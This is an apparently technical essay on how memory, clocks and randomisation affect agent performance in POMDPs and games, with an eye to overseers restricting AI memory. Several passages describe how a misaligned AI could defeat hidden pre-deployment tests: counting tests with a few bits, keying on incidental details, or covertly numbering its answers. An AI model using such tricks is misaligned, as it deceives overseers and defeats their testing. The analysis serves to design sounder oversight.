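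If there are several such decision points, α is the product of their separate probabilities. Without chance events, a player with perfect recall gets the best outcome for certain and a forgetful player can get it with probability α, so the value of recall is at most 1/α.

Berker and colleagues show how much forgetting can reduce an agent's chance of success. In their example, Lenny must choose L for the first n/2 rounds and R for the remaining n/2, and any departure from this order ends the game with nothing. With perfect recall he would always succeed, but his memory resets after each round, so he can do no better than toss a fair coin every time. This succeeds with probability 2^(−n), which is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and about 1 in a million for twenty.

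The loss depends on the mix of choices required, not just on how many there are. If Lenny had to choose L ten times in a row, he would need no memory. If he had to choose L nine times and R once, he would succeed about 3.9 per cent of the time, roughly 40 times as often as with five of each. A clock would remove the whole loss, because each round would then be a separate decision point.

#### Carrying a signal

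Chance makes memory valuable when the agent learns something and needs it later. In a second example, chance picks one of n signals with equal probability. Dory sees the signal and has to match it immediately, then again later when she can no longer see it. She gets 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. With perfect recall she always gets 1. If she forgets the signal, she has to guess the second answer, so her expected payoff is 1/n and the value of recall is n.

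*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* describes a maze that works like Dory's game with two signals.

In this 2025 paper, an agent walks down a corridor to a junction, where one direction leads to a reward of R at every later step and the other leads to no reward. An agent with its full history knows which direction is right and can collect roughly R/(1 − γ). If both directions are equally likely to be right, an agent with only its recent history can expect about half as much, because it knows where it is but not which way to turn.

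Berker and colleagues bound the loss in general using a branching factor β, which they define for each chance event by adding up its outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if no chance event can follow it, and otherwise as the largest β among the chance events that can. One signal with n values therefore has β = n, and ten yes-or-no signals in a row have β = 2^10 = 1,024. Without absentmindedness, the value of recall is at most the largest β in the game.

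Once a player with perfect recall has fixed its strategy, chance can lead it to at most β different endings. Its expected payoff is the sum of what those endings contribute, so at least one of them must contribute 1/β or more of the total. A forgetful player can play for that ending alone.

When a game has both chance and absentmindedness, the two bounds multiply, and the value of recall is at most the largest β/α. With a ten-valued signal and Lenny's ten rounds, the bound would be 10,240. But the value of recall in a real task can be far below the bound. Forgetting the signal wouldn't lower Dory's payoff if her payoff didn't depend on it, or if the signal were still on display when she answered the second time.

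### Twenty-eight test problems

Cohen and Parmentier measured the loss from forgetting on tasks that were not designed to penalize it. They took 28 problems from a public library, including small mazes, machine maintenance and web advertising, and gave the agent 20 steps in each. Most of the problems have fewer than 20 states. With up to an hour of computing per problem, their solver found either the best memoryless policy or one within 0.7 per cent of it, so poor search explains very little of the loss.

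The gaps to their upper bound on the value with memory are spread as follows:

| Gap to the upper bound | Problems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 5 | web-ad (0.0%), aircraftID (0.0%) |
| 1% to 10% | 9 | shuttle (7.7%), cheese (8.2%) |
| 10% to 20% | 6 | 4x4 (11.5%), parr95 (19.0%) |
| 20% to 50% | 4 | 4x3 (26.2%), network (36.0%) |
| Over 50% | 4 | paint (63.7%), web-mall (64.5%), stand-tiger (80.9%), tiger (122.2%) |

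The median gap is about 10 per cent. The paper's introduction puts 60 per cent of the problems within a 20 per cent gap, and *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) repeats that figure. In the detailed results, however, 20 of the 28 problems (71 per cent) have a gap within 20 per cent. The 60 per cent figure may belong to a different policy, one that uses past observations. Cohen and Parmentier give the same figure for that policy at the end of the paper, and 16 of its 28 results (57 per cent) are within 20 per cent.

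In the tiger problem, where the agent listens for a tiger before choosing between two doors, the loss exceeds 100 per cent because the memoryless policy's value is negative.

The largest gaps probably overstate how much performance an agent loses by forgetting, because the upper bound can be far above what any policy can achieve. Cohen and Parmentier also ran a leading solver that uses the full history on longer, discounted versions of the problems. On the four problems in the last row of the table, its results were still 57 to 82 per cent below the bound. We can't subtract one set of gaps from the other because the versions differ, but a policy with memory seems unlikely to come close to the bound on the shorter versions either.

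In another respect, the experiment may understate how much forgetting hurts performance. The policies have a clock, so they never meet the same decision point twice. The results therefore exclude all losses from absentmindedness, including the kind that ruins Lenny.

### Taking away the clock

*Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (Loch and Singh, 1998) gives results for memoryless policies without a clock on four problems, including Littman's grid. The policies are deterministic once training ends.

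| Problem | Memoryless policy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Littman's grid | 416 steps in total | 404 with the position known |
| Office with 89 states | Reaches the goal in 77% of trials | 58.6% for the most successful earlier policy with memory |
| 4x3 maze | 0.024 reward per step | 0.12 with memory |
| Shuttle | 1.02 reward per step | 1.81 with memory |

In the office problem, a perfect planner with memory would do at least as well as the memoryless policy, but the comparison didn't include one. The earlier methods tracked the agent's probable position among 89 states, using sensors that give the correct reading only 70 per cent of the time. These methods had more information than the memoryless policy but didn't use it well, so the result doesn't mean that forgetting helped.

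In the 4x3 maze, forgetting reduces the reward by 80 per cent. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for entering a penalty square, and loses 0.04 for each other step. Three squares look the same, and moving east from one of them leads into the penalty square. The best memoryless policy therefore goes north in all three. In the top left-hand corner, this means walking into the wall until the agent happens to slip sideways. Remembering one past observation raises the reward to 0.1124 per step, almost the full amount.

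The shuttle carries supplies between two space stations and has to back into the dock at each. It gets a reward of 10 for docking at the station it visited less recently and loses 3 if it hits a station while moving forward. Without memory, the best policy never moves forward, and the shuttle gets 44 per cent less reward. To avoid this loss, it needs its last two observations as well as the current one.

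Both problems also seem to be in Cohen and Parmentier's collection, since the numbers of states, actions and observations match. There, when the agent has a clock and a limit of 20 steps, the gaps are only 26 per cent for the maze and 8 per cent for the shuttle. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure performance differently. Still, the clock probably explains much of the difference, since an agent that knows the time can follow a timetable. Random slips would make the timetable less reliable over longer runs.

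### Losses from training

These figures all describe good memoryless policies, but ordinary training may not find one. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of an action from the reward it brings and the estimated value of the next observation. This can fail when different states look the same. In an example from Singh and colleagues, two situations lead to places that look the same, but only one of those places reliably leads to a payoff of 2. A one-step learner assigns both situations the same value because the next observation is the same.

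The error can spread to places the agent recognises. Crook and Hayes use a corridor of eight squares with the goal at the east end. The third and sixth squares look the same, but the agent should go east everywhere, so the best memoryless policy does as well as one with memory. However, a one-step learner averages the values of the two matching squares, which makes the third square look closer to the goal than it is. An agent in the fourth square may then turn back towards the third.

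Crook and Hayes ran two one-step algorithms in Littman's grid 100 times each, for a million steps per run. 64 of the policies from one algorithm and 81 from the other could reach the goal from every starting square, but none matched the best memoryless policy's total of 416 steps.

*Eligibility traces*, which are fading records of recent observations and actions, largely solved the problem by letting the algorithm credit a reward to choices made many steps earlier. The algorithm uses them only during training, so the finished policy still has no memory. With traces, the average total soon approached 416, in less than 100,000 steps for one of the algorithms. Loch and Singh explain that an ambiguous situation often leads to an unambiguous one later, and the trace connects the two.

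For policies that can depend on the time step, Van Zuijlen and Antunes improve the choices at one time step, recalculate, and move to the next, sweeping forwards and backwards through the task. No update lowers the expected reward. In an MDP, an algorithm can improve every time step at once. They update one step at a time because, under partial observation, changing an early action also changes which hidden states are likely to lie behind a later observation. On a random problem with 200 states, 50 observations and 50 actions, their method took 0.7 seconds to reach a result that took a gradient-based method 516 seconds.

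Van Zuijlen and Antunes compare only memoryless methods, so their results show that such policies now take less computation to find, but do not measure how much reward they give up. The method can also stop too early, since it guarantees only that no change at a single time step would help. Suppose an agent makes two choices, in situations that look the same apart from the time. It gets 1 for choosing L twice, 10 for choosing R twice and nothing for a mixture. If the method starts from L and L, changing either choice alone reduces the payoff to zero, so it stays there. The value of recall in this game is 1, but the agent gets only a tenth of the best payoff.

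One version of the method learns in a simulator that reveals the true state, then produces a policy that uses only observations. A developer who wants a memoryless agent can therefore train it with more information than it will have in use. This should reduce the performance lost in training, but it can't recover any performance that even the best memoryless policy gives up.

### What makes a task tolerant of forgetting

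Much depends on whether the agent can recover from a wrong guess. Return to the junction, with R = 1 and γ = 0.9, so that the right direction is worth 10. If the wrong direction is permanent, guessing is worth 5. Now suppose the wrong direction brings the agent back to the junction after d steps. A memoryless agent that tosses a coin at each visit has an expected value V, where

V = ½ · 10 + ½ · γ^d · V.

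This gives V = 8.4 if the detour takes two steps and 6.1 if it takes ten. With the two-step detour, forgetting reduces the value by 16 per cent instead of half. The agent has to be able to randomise, however, because a deterministic agent takes the same wrong turn at every visit, so its value stays at 5 however short the detour is.

In the opposite case, one wrong action does lasting or expensive damage. An agent that can't tell a safe situation from a dangerous one must then treat both as dangerous, as the shuttle does when it refuses to move forward. The loss from forgetting includes all the useful actions the agent gives up out of caution.

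The cost of forgetting also depends on whether the agent can still see the information it needs. If someone puts a sign at the junction, the agent no longer has to remember which way to turn. An overseer can provide this kind of information deliberately, for example by wiping an assistant's memory after each customer but attaching the current customer's file to every new message. The file still serves as a memory, but the overseer controls it.

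Letting an overseer choose what goes in the agent's file works well if the overseer knows which facts will matter. That is easy for a customer's order history. In an investigation lasting several months, a detail from the first week may become important only when another one turns up much later. If the overseer left the first detail out of the file, the agent has to act without it.

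## Deterministic policies and the value of randomising

Several of the forgetful agents described so far do better if they can randomise their actions. An overseer may still want to forbid this, because a deterministic agent is easier to check. The overseer can replay an incident by giving the agent the same information again, and one trial shows what the agent will always do with that information. If an agent misbehaves on a given input once in 1,000 times, at random, the overseer has to repeat that input about 3,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

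Determinism would also make the hidden tests of Chen and colleagues much more powerful. If their misaligned AI had to do the same thing every time, it would misbehave and fail the first test, because it would rather stay unused than always behave well after deployment. This works only if all the tasks look exactly alike. Otherwise a deterministic AI could use an irrelevant detail to decide when to misbehave, for example by behaving well only when a message has an even number of words. The overseer could replay every past case and still not know what the AI would do in the next one.

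### When determinism costs nothing

Suppose a policy takes action A at some decision point with probability p, and action B otherwise. If a run can reach that point only once, the expected payoff is

p · x + (1 − p) · y + z,

where x and y are the contributions of the two actions and z comes from runs that never get there. None of the three depends on p, so the payoff is a straight line in p and is highest at p = 0 or p = 1. The overseer can replace the coin toss with the better action and move on to the next decision point without ever lowering the payoff. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give this argument for any agent that never meets the same decision point twice, even if it forgets other things. Dory, who has to match a signal she no longer remembers, does as well by always naming the same signal as by guessing at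 random.

An agent that remembers its whole history never meets the same decision point twice, because its history gets longer at every step. *Randomness for Free* (2010) uses a slightly different argument to show that such an agent can be deterministic in a POMDP without losing value. If the agent tosses all its coins before it starts, each possible list of results turns the randomised policy into a deterministic one. The value of the randomised policy is the average of the values of these deterministic policies, so at least one of them is at least as good as the randomised policy.

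The same argument holds for policies with a clock, since each combination of time and observation occurs at most once. Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues prove in *Policy search by dynamic programming* that, over a finite horizon, the best deterministic memoryless policy with a clock is at least as good as any stochastic memoryless policy. One of their examples is a hallway in which the middle cells look alike and the robot may start on either side of the goal. Without a clock, a deterministic robot never reaches the goal from one of the sides, and a randomising robot takes time that grows at least with the square of the hallway's length. With a clock, the robot goes right for long enough to reach the goal from the left side, then goes left. This takes 21 steps summed over all starting cells, compared with 18 for a robot with full memory.

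Cohen and Parmentier use this result to limit their search to deterministic policies. Letting their agents randomise would not have raised the best memoryless value on any of their test problems.

MDPs look like an exception, because an agent without a clock may return to the same state many times. Determinism is still free there, since an agent that can see the state faces the same future at every return. Suppose it is in a room where it can press a button for a reward of 1 and stay, or leave for a final reward of x. If it presses with probability p each time, its value is

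V = (p + (1 − p)x) / (1 − γp).

With γ = 0.9, this rises steadily with p if x is below 10 and falls if x is above 10, so the best p is again 0 or 1. Müller and Montúfar show that when only one state can produce an observation, the value always has this form, one linear function divided by another, in the probabilities of the actions taken at that observation.

### The absent-minded driver

Reusing a choice causes problems when situations differ but the agent can't tell them apart. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver must take the second highway exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one.

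Always exiting gives him 0 and always continuing gives him 1. If he continues with probability q at each exit, he can expect

4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q².

The squared term appears because the payoff depends on two uses of the same choice. The curve now peaks between the two ends, at q = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3. A fair coin gives 1.25. Forbidding randomness therefore lowers the driver's best expected payoff by 1/3, or a quarter. Forgetting lowers it much more, since he would get 4 if he could count exits.

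The driver has to randomise again at each exit. If he tosses a coin once in the bar and follows the result all night, he is following one of the two fixed rules, and his average payoff can't exceed 1.

People disagree about what the driver should do once he is on the road. If he planned to continue with probability 2/3, then on reaching an exit he should assign probability 0.6 to its being the first. On that estimate, he would rather exit more often than he planned. The only plan he would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. The loss from determinism doesn't depend much on who is right, because even the 4/9 rule is worth about 1.19. An overseer who sets the policy in advance can also choose 2/3.

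Other payoffs make the loss much larger. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that whenever a decision point can recur, some payoffs make randomising strictly better. In their proof, the only reward comes at an ending that requires two different actions at the same decision point. Every fixed rule then gets nothing, as in Lenny's game, while any policy that randomises over all the actions gets some reward on average. In the two-state example from Singh and colleagues, the absolute gain from randomising has no upper limit.

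### How much randomness a memoryless policy needs

A memoryless agent that needs to randomise may not need to do so at every observation. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, call an observation ambiguous if more than one state can produce it. They prove that some optimal memoryless policy randomises only at ambiguous observations. A deterministic policy uses one action per observation. With U ambiguous observations and A actions, the optimal policy adds at most U(A − 1) actions to that total, and some problems require all of them.

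The example maze has 13 cells, four moves and ten observations, two of which are ambiguous. Cells 3 and 9 look the same, and a memoryless robot that always makes the same move there loops and never reaches the reward, so it should choose between east and west at random. The theorem allows three extra actions for each ambiguous observation, or six in total, compared with 30 if the robot could randomise everywhere. An overseer could therefore forbid randomness at the other eight observations without any loss.

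Müller and Montúfar cite a later refinement showing that the agent never has to mix more actions at an observation than there are states that could have produced that observation. If two states produce the same observation, two actions are enough, even if the agent has a hundred to choose from. Sometimes the agent needs no randomness there, because a third action is acceptable in both states.

The theorem is less useful when observations are noisy. If every state has some chance of producing every observation, then every observation is ambiguous, and the U(A − 1) limit no longer rules anything out. This is probably true for an AI system that reads messages from strangers, since many different situations can produce the same words.

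### Chance in place of memory

Randomness can sometimes replace memory. *Trading memory for randomness* (Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger, 2004) studies Müller objectives, which are goals that depend only on which states an agent visits infinitely often. It shows that in an MDP, a memoryless agent that can randomise achieves any such goal as well as an agent with memory can.

For example, suppose a guard robot in a central room has to keep visiting a left room and a right room for ever. A deterministic memoryless policy sends it to the same side every time, so it fails even though the robot can see its state perfectly. The robot could alternate using one bit of memory, or toss a coin each time it returns to the centre, which takes it to both rooms infinitely often with probability 1. The earlier result for MDPs doesn't apply because it covers goals that add up rewards step by step, and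 this goal depends on the pattern of the whole run.

Randomising is a poor substitute for memory when timing matters. A robot that alternates between two rooms never misses the same room twice in a row, but one that chooses by coin toss has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the left room on all of any given ten trips. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) finds a similar limit in POMDPs. A randomising agent needs no memory to have some chance of reaching a goal, while a deterministic one may need memory that grows with the number of states. But to reach the goal with probability 1, even a randomising agent may need a number of memory states that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

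Randomising can also improve the performance of a machine with little memory. Suppose a machine with one bit of memory must classify a production line as good, with 1 defect in 10,000 items, or bad, with 1 in 100. It sets the bit to "bad" when it detects a defect, and after each sound item it resets the bit to "good" with probability 1/1,000. In the long run, it is wrong about 9 per cent of the time on either type of line. Without randomness, it must either reset at the first sound item or never reset, and in both cases it is wrong about half the time if the two types of line are equally common. A deterministic machine can match the random one by counting up to 240 sound items since the last defect, but it needs eight bits of memory to do so.

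Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, prove that there is no limit to how much memory randomising can save. For any memory size, there are problems in which every deterministic machine of that size does little better than guessing, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, adds that for any one problem, a deterministic machine can match a randomised one by using a fixed number of extra bits, however large the memory already is. A few extra bits are usually easy to add, but each one doubles the number of memory states an overseer might have to check. Berg (2020), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, finds that the rate at which error falls as machines gain states can be arbitrarily many times higher for randomised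 machines than for deterministic ones.

### Playing against an opponent

Memory can't make up for determinism when someone is trying to predict the agent. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A deterministic player loses every round to an opponent who knows its rule, even if the player remembers the whole game, because the opponent can use the same history to work out its next move.

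Budinich and Fortnow (2011) show in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that a player needs n random bits to be safe from any opponent over n rounds. If the player has only (1 − γ)n bits, an opponent can win by an average of at least γ per round. With 60 bits for 100 rounds, for example, the player can expect to lose by about 70 rounds to 30 or worse. The opponent lists the moves the player would make for every possible string of random bits, predicts the next move that appears in most of the remaining lists, and crosses out the lists that turn out wrong. Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining lists.

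With 60 bits, there are about 10^18 lists, so this attack quickly becomes impractical. Whether a faster attack exists depends on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, a player can stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient opponent can tell from coin tosses. In a long enough game, a seed of about √n bits keeps the opponent's advantage close to zero. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient opponent can exploit any efficient player that is even one bit short.

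Making an agent deterministic may make it easier to exploit. Suppose an AI auditor can check 10 invoices out of 100. If it picks them at random, it has a 10 per cent chance of catching a single fake, but if it follows a fixed rule that the fraudster has worked out, the fraudster can always put the fake among the 90 invoices it won't check.

### Recording the seed

As a compromise, the overseer can let the agent use a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long series of numbers, and record the seed. The overseer can then replay any run exactly. Checking the agent in advance is still harder than checking a deterministic one, because it may act differently with each seed. But the overseer can list and check every action the agent might take at each observation, and the theorem of Montúfar and colleagues suggests that this list can sometimes be short. This check would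 miss harm that comes only from an unlucky combination of actions.

How well the agent performs depends on how it uses the seed. Drawing a single number for the whole run is no better than the driver's coin toss in the bar. Drawing a new number at each step requires something to keep count of the numbers already used, and an agent that can read the count has a clock, which the driver could use to tell which exit he was at. An overseer who wants a memoryless agent should therefore run the generator outside the agent and pass the agent only the current number. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) shows that in some games, a player who wins with probability 1 under one definition of a randomised strategy loses with probability 1 under a weaker definition.

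Rereading the same random number also gives an agent a form of memory. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes a footballer who chooses a side for her penalty kick before the whistle and again before the kick, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. Separate coin tosses differ half the time, and if she always picks the same side, the goalkeeper can block the shot. A single coin toss that she could consult both times would make her choices match without making them predictable, but the paper excludes this because it would let her remember.

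When there is no opponent, the overseer can also choose the random seed. The driver's 4/3 is an average over all seeds, and a seed that makes him continue and then exit yields 4. Fixing that seed sets his action at each step in advance, so the result is a deterministic policy with a clock.

When the agent faces an opponent, the seed has to stay secret until the run is over, because anyone who knows it can predict every move. The overseer should draw a new seed for each run and publish the record only afterwards. The seed also has to be long enough that an opponent can't try every possible value. There are only about a million 20-bit seeds, so an opponent who knows the program could test them all against the first thirty or so moves and then predict the rest.

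## Agents with a small, fixed amount of memory

An overseer can give an agent a fixed amount of memory, and decide what kind, instead of letting it remember everything or nothing. One bit of memory was enough for the corridor robot and the guard robot that visits two rooms in turn.

*POMDP solution methods* (Braziunas, 2003) defines a finite-state controller as a set of memory states and two rules. One rule gives the action for each memory state, and the other gives the next memory state based on the current one and the new observation. In a stochastic controller, both rules can involve chance. A controller with a single memory state does the same thing at every step. A controller with one memory state per observation, which always moves to the one matching its latest observation, is a memoryless policy. Additional memory states let a controller keep information from earlier observations,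 but an agent that tracks its exact belief may need infinitely many.

A *sliding window* keeps the last N actions and the observations that go with them, and drops everything older. It is memoryless when N is 0 and has full memory when N equals the length of the task. We can treat a window as a controller with one memory state for each possible content of the window, but the number of states grows quickly with N. With three actions, two observations and N = 5, there are 2⁶ × 3⁵ = 15,552 possibilities.

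Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which an agent loses nothing by replacing its history with a summary. The summary must be as good as the full history for predicting both the next reward and the summary's own next value. The belief state always meets both conditions, but a window of recent observations generally doesn't, because an observation that has just dropped out of it may still matter.

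An agent with very little memory sometimes does as well as one with full memory. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman use a four-by-four grid in which every cell looks the same except the goal in the bottom right-hand corner. The best controller has two memory states and alternates between moving down and moving right. If moves always succeed, it gets from the top left-hand corner to the goal in six steps, as fast as an agent that can see its position. A memoryless agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two moves takes 7.9 steps on average, and one that always makes the same move gets stuck against a wall. The problems they tried were all tiny by current standards. Most needed no more than thirty memory states, and the largest, with 23 world states, needed only four.

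### Listening for a tiger

In the tiger problem, an agent faces two closed doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

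Suppose the agent has heard the tiger once, on the left. Opening the right-hand door is then worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5,

so it is better to pay 1 and listen again. A memoryless agent is in this position after every sound, however long it has been listening. It does best to listen for ever, losing 1 per step. Neither randomising nor a clock would help, which is why this problem had the largest gap in Cohen and Parmentier's tests.

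If the agent remembers two sounds and both came from the left, the probability that the tiger is behind the left-hand door rises to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.970. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is then about 6.7.

The agent doesn't need to remember the order of the sounds. Each sound on the left multiplies the odds in favour of the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound on the right divides them by the same amount. Only the lead of one side over the other matters. When Kaelbling and colleagues solved the discounted version of the problem, the best policy was to listen until one side led by two. This takes five memory states:

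| Memory state | Action | Next state if it hears "left" | Next state if it hears "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left leads by 2 | Open right-hand door | Level | Level |
| Left leads by 1 | Listen | Left leads by 2 | Level |
| Level | Listen | Left leads by 1 | Right leads by 1 |
| Right leads by 1 | Listen | Level | Right leads by 2 |
| Right leads by 2 | Open left-hand door | Level | Level |

We can work out how long the agent listens by grouping the sounds in pairs. The two sounds in a pair agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and the agent then opens a door. Otherwise they cancel out and it starts again. It therefore needs 1/0.745 = 1.34 pairs on average, or 2.68 sounds. Each sound reduces its reward by 1, so the 6.68 it expects from opening a door falls to about 4 per door.

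The next table compares this controller with three other rules, without discounting. The last column counts opening a door as a step.

| When the agent opens a door | Listens per door | Chance of the tiger | Net gain per door | Net gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one sound | 1 | 15% | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| When the last two sounds agree | 2.44 | 4.8% | 2.3 | 0.67 |
| When one side leads by two | 2.68 | 3.0% | 4.0 | 1.08 |
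| When one side leads by three | 4.24 | 0.5% | 5.2 | 0.98 |

Waiting for a lead of three earns more per door, but it takes so much longer that the agent earns less per step.

The second rule is the natural one for an agent whose window holds two sounds. It makes mistakes after a sequence such as left, right, right, where the last two sounds agree but the right leads by only one. No window can copy the five-state controller exactly, because a long run of alternating sounds can fill any window, and the agent then can't tell whether the two sides are level. But such runs are rare. The controller is still undecided after ten sounds only about once in 900 attempts, so a window that covers ten sounds and the previous door would do almost as well. Its policy would, however, need an entry for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten sounds.

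How much memory an agent needs also depends on how reliable its information is. If listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should wait for a lead of five, which takes eleven memory states. They know of no general limit on the size of the best controller for a problem of a given size.

### A few bits can defeat a hidden test

A small memory may restore most of an agent's performance, but it can also restore most of the behavior the overseer wanted to prevent. For example, the investment bot Bobble can steal Alice's money with only one bit of memory, which it uses to record whether its free trial is over.

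The hidden tests of Chen and colleagues are almost as fragile. Suppose a misaligned AI has to pass 50 tests before deployment. Six bits of memory are enough for it to count to 50, so it can behave well in every test and misbehave immediately afterwards.

A window is much safer than the six-bit counter here. If the AI sees only its last ten rounds, it can recognise the first ten tests, because its window isn't yet full. The other 40 look exactly like deployment, so the overseer in effect loses ten tests out of 50. For an AI with R = 9, which gains nine times as much from the bad action as it loses from the good one, the chance of passing rises from about 0.2 per cent to 0.55 per cent, compared with 100 per cent with the counter.

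The number of bits in a memory is a poor measure of how safe it is, because it doesn't measure how long the agent can keep a fact. A window of ten rounds can hold more bits than a counter, but it drops anything older than ten rounds, while a controller can keep a single fact indefinitely.

### When old information stops mattering

Limiting an agent to a short window of memory barely hurts its performance if it can quickly work out its situation from recent evidence. Suppose one observer watches a run from the start, and another joins N steps before the end with no idea what state the world is in. Both know how the world works, and from then on both update their beliefs using the same actions and observations. If their beliefs end up nearly the same, the first observer's extra history adds almost nothing. This convergence of beliefs is called *filter stability*.

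Suppose the first observer in the tiger problem is 97 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, and the second is 50 per cent sure. After three more sounds on the left, they are at 99.98 and 99.45 per cent, so the gap has shrunk from 47 percentage points to about half a point. But the gap has to shrink only on average, and two sounds on the right would instead have left them at 50 and 3 per cent, as far apart as before.

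Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, prove that this happens whenever each observation is informative enough. Take any two beliefs about the state, b and b′, and work out what each predicts for the next observation. The condition is

distance between the predictions ≥ κ × distance between b and b′

for some fixed κ above 0, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has κ = 1/2. Listening for the tiger has κ = 0.7. The condition says nothing about how the world moves from state to state. This is useful because an overseer can often add better sensors but can rarely change how the world works.

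For a task with S states and H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, Golowich and colleagues show that a window of order

log(SH/ε)/κ⁴

is enough to bring the total reward within ε of the best possible. The logarithm comes from how errors add up. If the window's belief is off by e on average, the policy loses at most 2eH² over the whole task. To lose no more than one unit of reward, e must be at most 1 in 20,000 for a task of 100 steps, and 1 in 2 million for 1,000 steps. But e falls exponentially as the window gets longer, so making it a hundred times smaller takes only a fixed number of extra steps.

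The theorem describes how the window grows, but a developer can't use it to choose a practical window length. The detailed proof guarantees only that the gap shrinks by a fraction κ⁴/2⁴⁰ per step, although the informal statement at the start of the paper leaves out the 2⁴⁰. At that rate, with κ = 0.7, halving the gap would take about 3 trillion steps. Beliefs can converge much faster than this, as they do in the tiger problem.

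The condition also excludes many of the tasks in which forgetting hurts performance most. If two states always look the same, then κ = 0, so the theorem doesn't apply to the corridor robot or to Littman's maze. The condition also requires at least as many possible observations as states. Even if every pair of states looks different, the condition can fail because two mixtures of states might predict the same observations. The theorem suits an agent whose sensors cover everything important, even if they are noisy.

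### Worlds that scramble their own past

Old information can also lose value because the world keeps changing at random. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, measure this by how much the next-state probabilities of different states overlap. Suppose one state leads to three possible next states with probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and another leads to them with probabilities (3/4, 0, 1/4). The overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for each next state, which is 1/3 + 0 + 1/4 = 7/12. It is 1 if the two states have the same next-state probabilities and 0 if they have no next state in common.

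Let δ_T be the smallest such overlap across all pairs of states and all actions, and δ_O the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. If

c = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_O)

is below 1, the expected gap between the two observers' beliefs shrinks by at least a factor of c at each step. The best policy with a window of N steps then loses at most K(cγ)^N, where γ is the discount factor and K is a constant that depends on the problem. With δ_T = 0.6 and δ_O = 0.3, for example, c is 0.68, and c¹⁰ is about 0.02. If δ_T is above 1/2, the beliefs converge however poor or precise the sensors are.

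Sharper sensors make this condition harder to meet because they reduce δ_O, and Golowich and colleagues object to an earlier result of this type for that reason. The tiger problem fails the condition, with c = 1.7, because listening doesn't move the tiger. But the condition is only sufficient, and Kara and Yüksel find that beliefs can converge when it fails.

A more serious limitation for far-sighted agents is that the bound requires γ to be below 1/(4a + 1), where a measures how strongly a change in the agent's present belief can affect its next one. If a = 1, γ must be below 0.2, so a reward two steps away counts for less than 4 per cent of an immediate one. A second theorem in the same paper allows larger values of γ, but its bound is small only if the two observers end up close after every possible sequence of observations, however unlikely.

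Other results show that a good window exists but don't give its length. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) cites an earlier proof that, for some tasks judged by their average cost, a long enough window gets as close to the best possible result as we like. An overseer could take this as a reason to try longer windows, but it doesn't show when a window is long enough.

### One early signal

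*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) says that guarantees for windows seem hopeless unless old observations matter less over time, because the important information could be arbitrarily far in the past. Suppose Dory's signal is a red or green light, and she then has to walk 1,000 steps down a featureless corridor before pressing the matching button. Any step except forward ends the run. With a window of 900 steps, she has to guess, and any longer window also fails if the corridor is long enough. One extra bit of lasting memory is enough for a perfect score at any length.

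Both sets of theorems exclude this task. Inside the corridor, a red run and a green run look the same, so κ = 0. They also never lead to the same next state, so δ_T = 0.

Dory fails only because she has no spare choices along the corridor that she could use to record the light's color. If she could walk on either side, she could keep left after a red light and right after a green one. A window containing only her last move would then be enough for her to choose the correct button 1,000 steps later.

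*Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, describes a cart that can use the same method. The cart has to drive from an unloading station to a loading station and back, but it can't see whether it is loaded, and the places in between look alike. If it remembered only its observations, it would have to remember them as far back as the last station. If it also remembers its last move, one step of memory is enough, because it can keep going in the same direction until it reaches a station.

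This weakens the case for using windows in hidden tests. An AI that answers in free text could number its answers inconspicuously, for example through its choice of opening words. If its window includes even one earlier answer, it can read the last number and add one. To prevent this, the overseer would have to remove the AI's own answers from the window or leave the AI no harmless way to vary them.

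### Writing things down

An agent can also store information in its surroundings. People do this when they write a shopping list or leave a book by the door so they remember to take it to work. Peshkin and colleagues call this *stigmergy*, a word for the way the results of an insect's activity prompt its next activity.

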